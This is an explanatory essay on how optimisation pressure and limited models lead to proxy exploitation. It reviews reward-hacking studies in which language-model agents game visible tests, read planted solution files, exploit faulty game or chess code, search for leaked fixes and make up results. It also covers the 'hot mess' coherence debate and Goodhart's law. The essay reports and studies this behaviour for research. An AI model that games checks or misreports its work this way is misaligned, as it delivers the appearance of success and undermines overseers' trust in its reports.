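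The essay *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* distinguishes two ways the good behaviour can end. The model may learn of a new strategy, or it may gain the power to carry one out. In the essay's example, a city trains a system to speed up traffic by controlling the lights, and the system learns to keep queues at red lights short. Later the city also lets it control the road signs. The system then sends drivers on long detours, which shortens the queues but lengthens the journeys. The essay concedes that the city would probably notice the longer journeys and correct the system, and that no truly catastrophic case came to mind.

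A model doesn't need a false belief for this to happen, because a short search can have the same effect. Suppose a program draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. For 99% of plans, the score equals the plan's true value, a random number between 0 and 1. The other 1% exploit a fault in the scoring, so they score 2 but are worth nothing. The expected true value of the chosen plan is

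0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

| Plans compared | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

Searching through more plans helps up to about ten, because the program finds better ordinary plans and rarely finds one that exploits the fault in the reward. Beyond that, it becomes increasingly likely to find such a plan.

### Translation with limited and exact search

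Translation systems of the late 2010s had a fault of this kind. A neural translation model gives each translation a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives the individual tokens. A separate program searches for a translation with a high probability. The usual method, *beam search*, extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. The number it keeps is the beam size.

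Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for a model's most probable translation. Each extra token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program abandons a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

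| Search method | Missed the most probable output | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partial translation at a time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For just over half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

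A model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a good one. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If the model gives stopping before the first word a probability of 0.1%, the empty translation scores higher. The problem should get worse with length, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the top-scoring output was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

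Banning very short outputs did not fix the problem. When the researchers required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many came out only slightly longer than that. On a subset of sentences, they also fixed the length of the translation. Exact search scored 37.0, the same as beam search, when it had to match the length of the beam-search translation, and 37.9 when it had to match the length of the human translation. Exact search therefore did no harm once the length was fixed, but the small gain came from knowing the right length rather than from searching more.

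A larger and more highly optimised model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, about half the smaller model's share. Greater capacity probably made the score more accurate, while more search exposed the errors that remained. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes an English–German system whose translation quality under ordinary beam search peaked at a beam size of 10, then fell at larger sizes as translations became too short.

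The result does not extend to every language task. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that produce the right form of a word, such as a past tense. The empty output was almost never the most probable one, and the simplest search often found the output that was. The translation systems show that a limit on search can hide a serious fault in the quantity a system maximises, but they are not strictly examples of suboptimality alignment, because engineers wrote the search program and chose its objective.

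### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

In reinforcement learning, the reward itself may be faulty. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They paired each faulty reward with a true reward, which they used only to evaluate the agents. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' models by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

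In one traffic task, the designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Cars join a highway from a side road, and the agent controls some of the joining cars. Small networks learned to merge them into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the joining cars so that they never merged.

Suppose a policy is rewarded for the average speed of 20 cars, with 18 on the highway and two waiting to join. If the two merge, all 20 travel at 25 metres per second. If they stay put, the 18 travel at 30 and the two at zero, so the average is 27. The policy therefore gets a higher reward when the two cars never merge, even though their drivers never reach their destinations.

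For five of the nine faulty rewards, more capable policies earned a lower true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward fell abruptly when the network passed a certain size and switched to a different strategy. Tests on networks just below that size would have given little warning. In the COVID task, for instance, the reward ignored political cost, and the larger network imposed restrictions well before the public could see any sign of infections.

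Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of capability, each in a single task. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps, and finer steps lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more accurate infection data lowered the true reward slightly.

The other four faulty rewards did no such harm. In one, Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, but judged them by the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game score rose. A flawed reward therefore does such harm only if the agent can reach some behaviour that scores higher on the faulty reward than good behaviour does.

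### Newer evidence on model size

Results from later studies of language models are more mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports the idea of a threshold. In its coding environment, visible cheating appeared only in models above a certain size, which also showed a measurable ability to reason about what the evaluator would accept. A model that can't predict how the evaluator works is unlikely to exploit it deliberately.

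*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that check whether the features work together, as the written instructions require. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking by the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. Every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps.

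This gap partly measures inability. A weak model may implement each feature without exploiting the tests but fail to connect the features, which also produces a large gap. Some agents did clearly cheat, including one that submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but the trend across models does not show that weaker models cheat more often. There is stronger evidence that extra search did not close the gap. In several set-ups, the worst cases became more severe as the agent kept revising its program, as the example of random plans would suggest.

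*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of different sizes that answer questions about images. Larger models cheated less, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters trained with the better of two rewards. Even at that size, training with the worse reward made the models worse on average. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems, cheating generally fell as models solved more of them. However, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often on the ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. The results also don't rule out that cheating had moved to harder problems.

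Part of the disagreement probably comes from the rewards being faulty in different ways. In the traffic task, stopping the cars scores higher than any honest solution, so even a very skilled driver has an incentive to stop them. In a programming task, a correct program already passes every test, so a better programmer gains nothing by cheating, except perhaps saved effort.

### When the shortcut is easier than the task

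The second effect is that a limit makes cheating more likely. A policy tends to cheat when the shortcut is easier for it to find than the intended solution. Whether such cheating counts as misalignment depends on the definition.

Training can turn a rare shortcut into a strong habit when the honest method usually fails. Suppose a model tries the honest method in 99% of attempts and a shortcut in 1%, and the shortcut works 90% of the time. On an easy task, where the honest method works 95% of the time, shortcuts make up 0.9% of the attempts that earn reward. On a hard task, where the honest method works 0.1% of the time, they make up 90%. Training reinforces rewarded attempts, so the model becomes slightly more honest on the easy task and quickly learns to cheat on the hard one.

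*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on hard mathematics and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In some versions the question leaked the answer, and in others the checker accepted certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit both. One model that had learned to use leaked answers in mathematics failed when those answers were replaced with wrong ones, although its written reasoning often looked like an honest attempt.

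The researchers then disguised the leaked answer behind up to three steps of arithmetic. A model with 7 billion parameters took longer to learn the shortcut with each added step, but it ended with a reward close to the maximum in every version. Hiding a shortcut may therefore only delay the problem if the shortcut stays easier than the task and training continues long enough. The experiment varied only the difficulty of the shortcut, so it doesn't show what happens when the task becomes harder.

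### Harder tasks with the same shortcuts

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the task instead. They gave five language models three games and access to a set of files. The files contained two planted shortcuts, a copy of the solution and a fault in the game's code, and the program automatically recorded any use of them. Each game had five levels of difficulty:

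| Game | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | 6 guesses | 2 guesses |
| Tower of Hanoi (move a stack of disks) | 3 disks | 7 disks |
| 15-Puzzle (slide tiles into order) | 5 random shuffles | 50 random shuffles |

The rate of cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. The Tower of Hanoi is a good test because the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 127. Wordle is a less clear test because cutting the number of guesses leaves the puzzle unchanged. Even a perfect player usually loses with two guesses, so the Wordle result applies to tasks that are nearly impossible to complete honestly.

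Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs. If the true rate were 30%, the measured rate would often fall anywhere from 10% to 50%, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step in it. The program also counts opening the solution file as cheating, even if the model did it out of curiosity. But the models' written reasoning suggests that many cases were deliberate, since some described the fault as an exploit before using it.

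In a separate Wordle experiment with 30 runs per combination, cheating fell steadily as Roth and colleagues made the solution file harder to find. Two of the models cheated every time when the instructions gave the file's location, and never when they had to look for it. A model might reasonably take being told the location as permission to read the file, so the runs that gave the location are weak evidence of cheating.

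The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, all older than today's leading ones, on longer office-like work such as cleaning data and searching logs. Each task has a standard and a hard version with the same available shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. No model cheated less often on the hard versions than on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions but cheated in 1.8% of runs on the hard ones.

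Thaman concludes that models turn to shortcuts when honest work becomes complex enough. A simpler explanation is that longer tasks give a model more chances to come across one. If a model cheats at a rate r over 12 steps and each step carries the same risk, its rate over 23 steps should be

1 − (1 − r)^(23/12)

The last column of the table gives this prediction.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Predicted from extra steps alone |
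|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

The extra steps could account for the whole increase in the three models that cheated most. The hard tasks seem to have had a further effect on the other four, but those rates come from very few cases. Thaman notes that the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant by itself. The evidence is that all 13 models moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 tries. This doesn't identify the cause, because a side effect of the harder versions could have affected every model.

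One such side effect is time pressure, because the hard versions also had tighter limits on time and memory. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up its results and gave "time constraints" as the reason. A model under a deadline may cheat on work it could have finished with more time, so a cleaner experiment would make the task harder without changing the deadline.

### How much depends on training and on the environment

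Cheating rates often vary more between models than with task difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of standard runs, compared with 0.6% for V3, although their success rates were similar, at 81% and 78%. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded in about 88% of runs, but o3 cheated in 11.8% and Opus in none. Neither pair isolates a single cause, but ability alone does not determine how often a model cheats.

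The environment also strongly affects how often models cheat. Thaman restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading program and checked intermediate steps more strictly. Across all models, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This suggests that the models could have honestly completed many of the tasks they cheated on. If every case of cheating had been a success that the model could not otherwise achieve, the success rate would have dropped by almost six points. This comparison is rough because some of the cheating runs probably failed anyway, but inability is unlikely to explain all of the cheating, and some models seem to take a shortcut just because it is quicker.

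*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1% of solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell when the agents had more data, which makes an honest model easier to fit. But the rate was only 16.3% on a task whose data contained no real signal, so an honest agent could not do well. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the cheating, since it would predict one of the highest rates on that task. The shortcut may have been harder to spot there, or the agents may have recognised that there was nothing to learn and reported this.

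A habit of cheating can also persist where it cannot work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight coding models 20 real software problems, with three runs for each. The published fix was not in the environment and the models had no internet access, but nearly every model still searched for it, typically after starting honestly and getting stuck. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, did not, apart from one search that was probably ordinary engineering work.

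The attempts were concentrated on the harder problems, but Gui measured difficulty indirectly, by the spread of scores over repeated runs. This spread is highest when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A problem that every model always fails would have no spread, so it would look easy. Some of the recorded behaviour, such as listing the software installed on the machine, could be a reasonable part of the work.

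Gui interprets the searches as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak the answer. If so, it matters how easy the shortcut was during training as well as how easy it is in the current task. The study did not examine how developers trained the models, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### Ability, difficulty and the ease of the shortcut

A simple model can combine the two effects for tasks where an honest solution already earns full marks. Suppose a policy tries to solve the task honestly and considers a shortcut only if it fails. Then

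cheating rate = w × S × (1 − H)

H is the chance that the policy solves the task honestly, S is the chance that it finds a working shortcut, and w is its tendency to use one. Greater ability raises both H and S, so it can raise or lower the rate of cheating.

Let a be the policy's ability, d the difficulty of the task and k the difficulty of finding the shortcut, all on the same scale. Let H = 1/(1 + e^(d − a)) and S = 1/(1 + e^(k − a)), so that each chance is 50% when ability equals the corresponding difficulty. The table assumes that the policy always uses a shortcut it finds (w = 1).

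| Ability | Easy task (d = 2, k = 4) | Hard task (d = 8, k = 4) | Hard task, hidden shortcut (d = 8, k = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | under 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% | under 1% |
| 4 | 6% | 49% | 2% |
| 6 | 2% | 78% | 10% |
| 8 | under 1% | 49% | 25% |
| 10 | under 1% | 12% | 10% |

In every column, cheating first rises with ability, as the policy becomes able to find the shortcut, and then falls as it becomes able to do the task. The peak is at the ability halfway between k and d. Studies of models on opposite sides of a peak would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether more capable models cheat more. At any given ability, a harder task raises the rate of cheating and a better-hidden shortcut lowers it, which matches the direction of most results from Roth and colleagues and from Thaman.

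The model leaves out rewards like the one for average speed, where the exploit scores higher than any honest solution. Under such rewards, cheating keeps rising with ability, regardless of the chance of an honest solution. Policies also sometimes use a shortcut without trying the task first, so the model can underestimate cheating on easy tasks.

Willingness to cheat is hard to measure because it varies with the kind of shortcut. In Roth and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-5.4 never read a planted solution but exploited faulty game code in 28% of runs. They also found that explicitly forbidding exploits reduced cheating in all five models tested this way, though not to zero. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule in the prompt lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points, and one model cheated more with the rule than without it.

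The formula also suggests why cheating may not fall in practice as models improve: people tend to give better models harder tasks. Suppose a model's ability rises from 4 to 10 while the difficulty of its tasks rises from 2 to 8. It still solves 88% of them honestly, but it now finds the shortcut almost every time instead of half the time, so its cheating rate doubles from 6% to 12%.

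## Whether limited policies fail systematically or at random

A policy that can't fully do its task may fail in the same way on every attempt or in a different way each time. If its errors vary, an operator can often filter them out by running it several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't work when it keeps making the same error. Consistent errors could also amount to pursuing a wrong goal, so researchers have tried to measure which kind dominates as models improve.

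### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is the number y, and a model's answer f varies from run to run. Writing E for the average over runs, the model's mean squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first part is the squared *bias*, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. The second is the *variance*, which measures how much the answers scatter around that average.

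For example, suppose a repair will take 10 days and two models estimate how long it will take:

| Model | Estimates | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Variance / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Averaging four runs cuts model B's expected error from 4 to 1 but leaves model A's at 4.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the last column *incoherence*, or *error-incoherence* in a later version. They compute it for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. This split measures how a single trained model's answers vary between runs, whereas the three-part split of excess loss compares different policies.

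### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein, who also worked on that study, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. If it holds for AI, a very intelligent system would be unlikely to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, organisms, well-known humans and organisations. Five people then ranked them all by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well each entity's behaviour fits a consistent set of goals. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, higher intelligence went with lower coherence. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive.

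Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One was that its survey measured opinions about coherence rather than actual behaviour. Another was that people tend to list notable organisations, and an organisation can become notable by being clever or well coordinated. The two qualities could then be negatively related among the listed organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

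A third reader argued that incoherence offers little protection against a much more powerful agent, since people kill amoebas with bleach even though human goals are muddled. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this by treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share of it used coherently. By this measure, an agent with a capability of 100 that uses half of it coherently is more effective (50) than an agent with a capability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently (9).

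### Errors and the length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, on four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of hard science questions;
- MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions;
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software problems and unit tests check the result;
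- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, for instance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, although the researchers chose that question because its variance was among the highest.

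Difficulty could explain this pattern, because models reason longer and make more mistakes on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and did the same with the number of actions on SWE-bench. The longer half was much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but not every other explanation. A longer chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible, whichever model writes it. A model may also reason longer on the runs where it happens to be unsure.

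The effect of reasoning budgets suggests that long reasoning is more a symptom than a cause of incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself caused incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. But bias builds up too, and in the simplest case its square grows faster than the variance. Suppose each step adds an independent error with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After n steps, the squared bias is 0.0001n² and the variance is 0.01n. Incoherence, the variance as a share of the two combined, then falls from 0.99 after one step to 0.5 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000.

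The rise they observed must therefore have some further cause, such as an early random choice that changes the rest of the run. Two later studies give some evidence that errors within a run depend on one another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that the rate of spontaneous fabrications fell from 0.74 to 0.29 as Qwen3 models got larger. But one fabrication made the next 1.71 times as likely in the largest model, compared with 1.08 times in the smallest.

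In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of individual checks and 28.7% of whole tasks. If failures had been independent, it would have passed only 13.8% of the tasks, so its failures were clustered within certain tasks. Some of this clustering may be because some tasks are hard throughout.

Averaging several answers reduced incoherence much more reliably than longer reasoning did. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 32 answers removed about 97% of it, while bias stayed the same. This works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

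### Model size and a flaw in the measure

Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

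*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, criticises the abstract for emphasising increases in incoherence, although Gemma 3's incoherence fell in four of the five groups. One of the researchers replied that the relationship was complex, and that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent.

A more serious problem is that the measure tends to rise with accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the right option counts as 1 and the others as 0, the mean squared error is 2(1 − p), of which 2p(1 − p) is variance. Incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore p. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that is right 10% of the time scores 0.1, although both depart from their usual answer 10% of the time.

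In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in the log-probability version of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues mainly used. On this version, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, and one that spreads its answers evenly over three options scores 0.940.

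Over a whole test, they show that incoherence is roughly the share of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the share that are wrong. The table applies this to two imaginary models on a test of 100 questions:

| Model | Always gives the same wrong answer | Usually right | Departs from its usual answer | Wrong | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 questions | 50 questions, 80% of the time | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |
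| Large | 5 questions | 95 questions, 95% of the time | 4.75% | 9.75% | 0.49 |

The large model changes its answer less than half as often, but its incoherence is almost three times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models therefore give more consistent answers, even where scattered errors make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

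This flaw does not explain why incoherence rose with reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on the questions that took more reasoning, and lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce measured incoherence.

### Transformers trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the right goal was fully known. They used the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a point in four dimensions, b is the function's lowest point, and A is a matrix that sets how sharply the function curves in each direction. They chose A so that the sharpest curvature was 50 times the gentlest. *Steepest descent* repeatedly takes a short step in the direction the function falls fastest, which often does not point at b. For example, in two dimensions, with curvatures of 1 and 50 and b at zero, the slope at the point (1, 0.1) is (1, 5), so the optimiser moves mostly along the second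 coordinate, although the first is further from zero.

The researchers generated 20,000 such paths of 4,096 steps each. They trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, with numbers written as digits. They then ran each model from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, using its own predictions to determine each step. Bias measured how far the average finishing point was from b, and variance measured how much the finishing points scattered.

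Larger models followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to b, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If this were true in general, more capable models would fail mostly because they pursued the right goal unreliably.

The LessWrong critique points out that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else. The decline in that bias therefore does not show how quickly a wrong aim would disappear. The training paths also all led to b, so no proxy could score as well as the intended objective, whereas "go right" did in CoinRun.

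The models also always chose the most probable digit, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from chance. Suppose a model moves along a line towards b, which is at zero, and always stops a quarter of the way short of it. From −1 it finishes at −0.25, and from 1 it finishes at 0.25. The average finishing point is zero, so the whole error counts as variance under this measure, even though the model falls short in the same way each time.

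### Scattered errors and dangerous competence

In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

According to the LessWrong critique, a high share of variance in a model's error is weak evidence about how dangerous the model is, because a model could have a tiny error that is almost all variance and still be able to pursue a harmful goal. A member of the team replied that this would still be a better position, because any wrong goal would be less consistent between runs and over time.

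That reply is weaker when a model can do the harm in a single run. In Thaman's tests, o3 cheated in 11.8% of standard runs. If honest work counts as right and cheating as wrong, the squared-error version of the measure gives an incoherence of about 0.88, even though the model may have cheated competently each time it cheated. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, a company that runs it a thousand times should expect about ten harmful runs.

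The research team conceded part of the argument about terminology. One member agreed that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team accepts that, by this standard, a broken model that gives one answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Variation is also not always a fault, since the best player in games such as rock-paper-scissors varies its moves at random.

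The critique also argues that the paper ignores models that deliberately hide a wrong goal. The team answered that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently produce an outcome its designers did not want. But it would produce that outcome only when it acted on the goal. If it behaved well in every test, there would be no error to split into bias and variance.

One commenter gave the best reason to take the results seriously: a very competent agent with the wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent way, because it can work out the best action for that goal and take it. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that an agent is not both very competent and pursuing the wrong goal. This evidence is weak when the tests are unlikely to reveal a wrong goal.

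### Tests of newer models

Hägele and colleagues ran their study in the summer of 2025, and the models they tested are now well behind the leading ones. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked 175 questions meant to be clear and important enough that a consistent model would not change its position. They collected 20 answers to each question, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time.

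On average, the models gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also used methods from earlier studies to train versions of GPT-4.1 on narrow kinds of bad behaviour, and these versions were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave the equivalent of about 2.4 positions and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Narrow training of this kind can therefore produce a model that behaves badly without reliably pursuing any one goal.

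This test used short questions with little or no reasoning, so it does not replicate the main finding about reasoning length. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, using 15 models on two benchmarks. They define an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its probability of completing the task. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that has an even chance at every task scores 0, although both succeed half the time. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability, which combines consistency with several other measures, improved much less than accuracy. Agents thus still commonly fail inconsistently on long tasks, but this study did not test whether such failures increase with the length of reasoning.

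### Which limits should produce which pattern

Hägele and colleagues did not separate the effects of capacity, architecture and search, so what follows is reasoning from the earlier examples and not an experimental finding.

A lack of capacity should mostly cause systematic errors. The best straight-line fit to y = x² is wrong by the same amount every time it is evaluated at the same x, and a classifier too small to fit rare cases as well as common ones gets the rare cases wrong on every run.

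Architectural limits should also cause systematic errors when they hide a distinction the policy needs, but the training method can change this. The word-counting filter always treats the two messages about the account alike. The driving student steers into the tree every time if training minimises squared error, but picks a side at random if training uses cross-entropy. In the corridor with identical cells, the best policy the agent can express includes some randomness. An agent whose context is too short may behave differently from run to run, depending on what its summary keeps.

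Limited search can cause either systematic or random failures. A chess program that always searches three half-moves ahead makes the same mistake whenever it reaches the same position. The chess network that keeps switching between winning plans is inconsistent from move to move, but it would make the same switches if the game were replayed. A program that samples plans at random will make different mistakes on different runs.

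More search may then turn scattered errors into systematic ones. In the earlier example of a faulty score, 1% of plans exploit the fault, and the program always chooses such a plan if it finds one:

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a plan that exploits the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

With ten plans, the failure looks like an occasional accident, but with 1,000 it happens almost every time. Hägele and colleagues have a similar worry about badly specified objectives. They expect both variance and the model's own bias to shrink as models become more capable, which would leave the bias in the objective as the main source of error.

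## Does unavoidable error imply dangerous misalignment?

No trained policy fits its objective perfectly. If every misfit became dangerous under enough optimisation, the only safe course would be to optimise less. Maier and colleagues argue for roughly this conclusion in five steps:

- Every trained model misses its specified objective somewhat.
- The specified objective also misses what the developer wants, because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula.
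- Under strong optimisation, such gaps can make results worse by the developer's own standard.
- Nobody can work out in advance how much optimisation is too much.
- Developers therefore need to limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, by stopping training early or by restricting the policy class.

Researchers who warn of dangerous misalignment fear irreversible loss of control. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources, so they expect strong optimisation to favour these behaviours, along with resistance to correction.

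The first step is true but weak, since an email filter that misses one message satisfies it. The second is also hard to deny for systems meant to satisfy human preferences. Even an instruction to win at chess left out something the researchers wanted in tests cited by Maier and colleagues, where reasoning models such as o3 registered wins by exploiting flaws in the chess software.

### Goodhart's law

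*Goodhart's law* is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For their third step, Maier and colleagues rely on two papers that express it mathematically. In both, each option's score is its true value plus an error. Optimising means discarding every option that scores below a threshold, and optimising harder means raising the threshold.

The result depends partly on the *tails* of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normally distributed errors have light tails, so an error ten times the usual size practically never occurs. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, the chance of an error above x might fall only as 1/x³, so doubling x cuts that chance to an eighth.

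El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, mostly assume that an option's error is independent of its true value:

| True values | Errors | Average true value as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
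| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps rising |

In the third case, at least 49 points of a score of 50 come from error, so we can infer almost nothing about an option's true value from that score. Further optimisation then only reverses earlier gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in such cases, if scores and true values have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than roughly the top 14% of options can be counterproductive.

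Worse results require errors that depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every true value, but heavier tails for worse options. Selecting for high scores then drives the average true value down without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study two further cases of dependence. In the first, true values and errors are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the remaining options is about

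m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They show that harder optimisation keeps helping if true values vary more than errors do. For example, if true values have a variance of 1, errors have a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is 0, raising the threshold by 1 point raises the average true value by 0.8. But if the error variance is 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the average true value falls by 0.25. Harder optimisation can therefore do harm even with light tails, when errors are large and favour bad options.

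In their second case, the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options, and the true value drops to its minimum. It drops faster when the errors have a lighter tail. This result fits poorly with what Maier and colleagues infer from the two papers, which is that the outcome depends mainly on which tail is heavier. They acknowledge, however, that the theorems cover only specific distributions.

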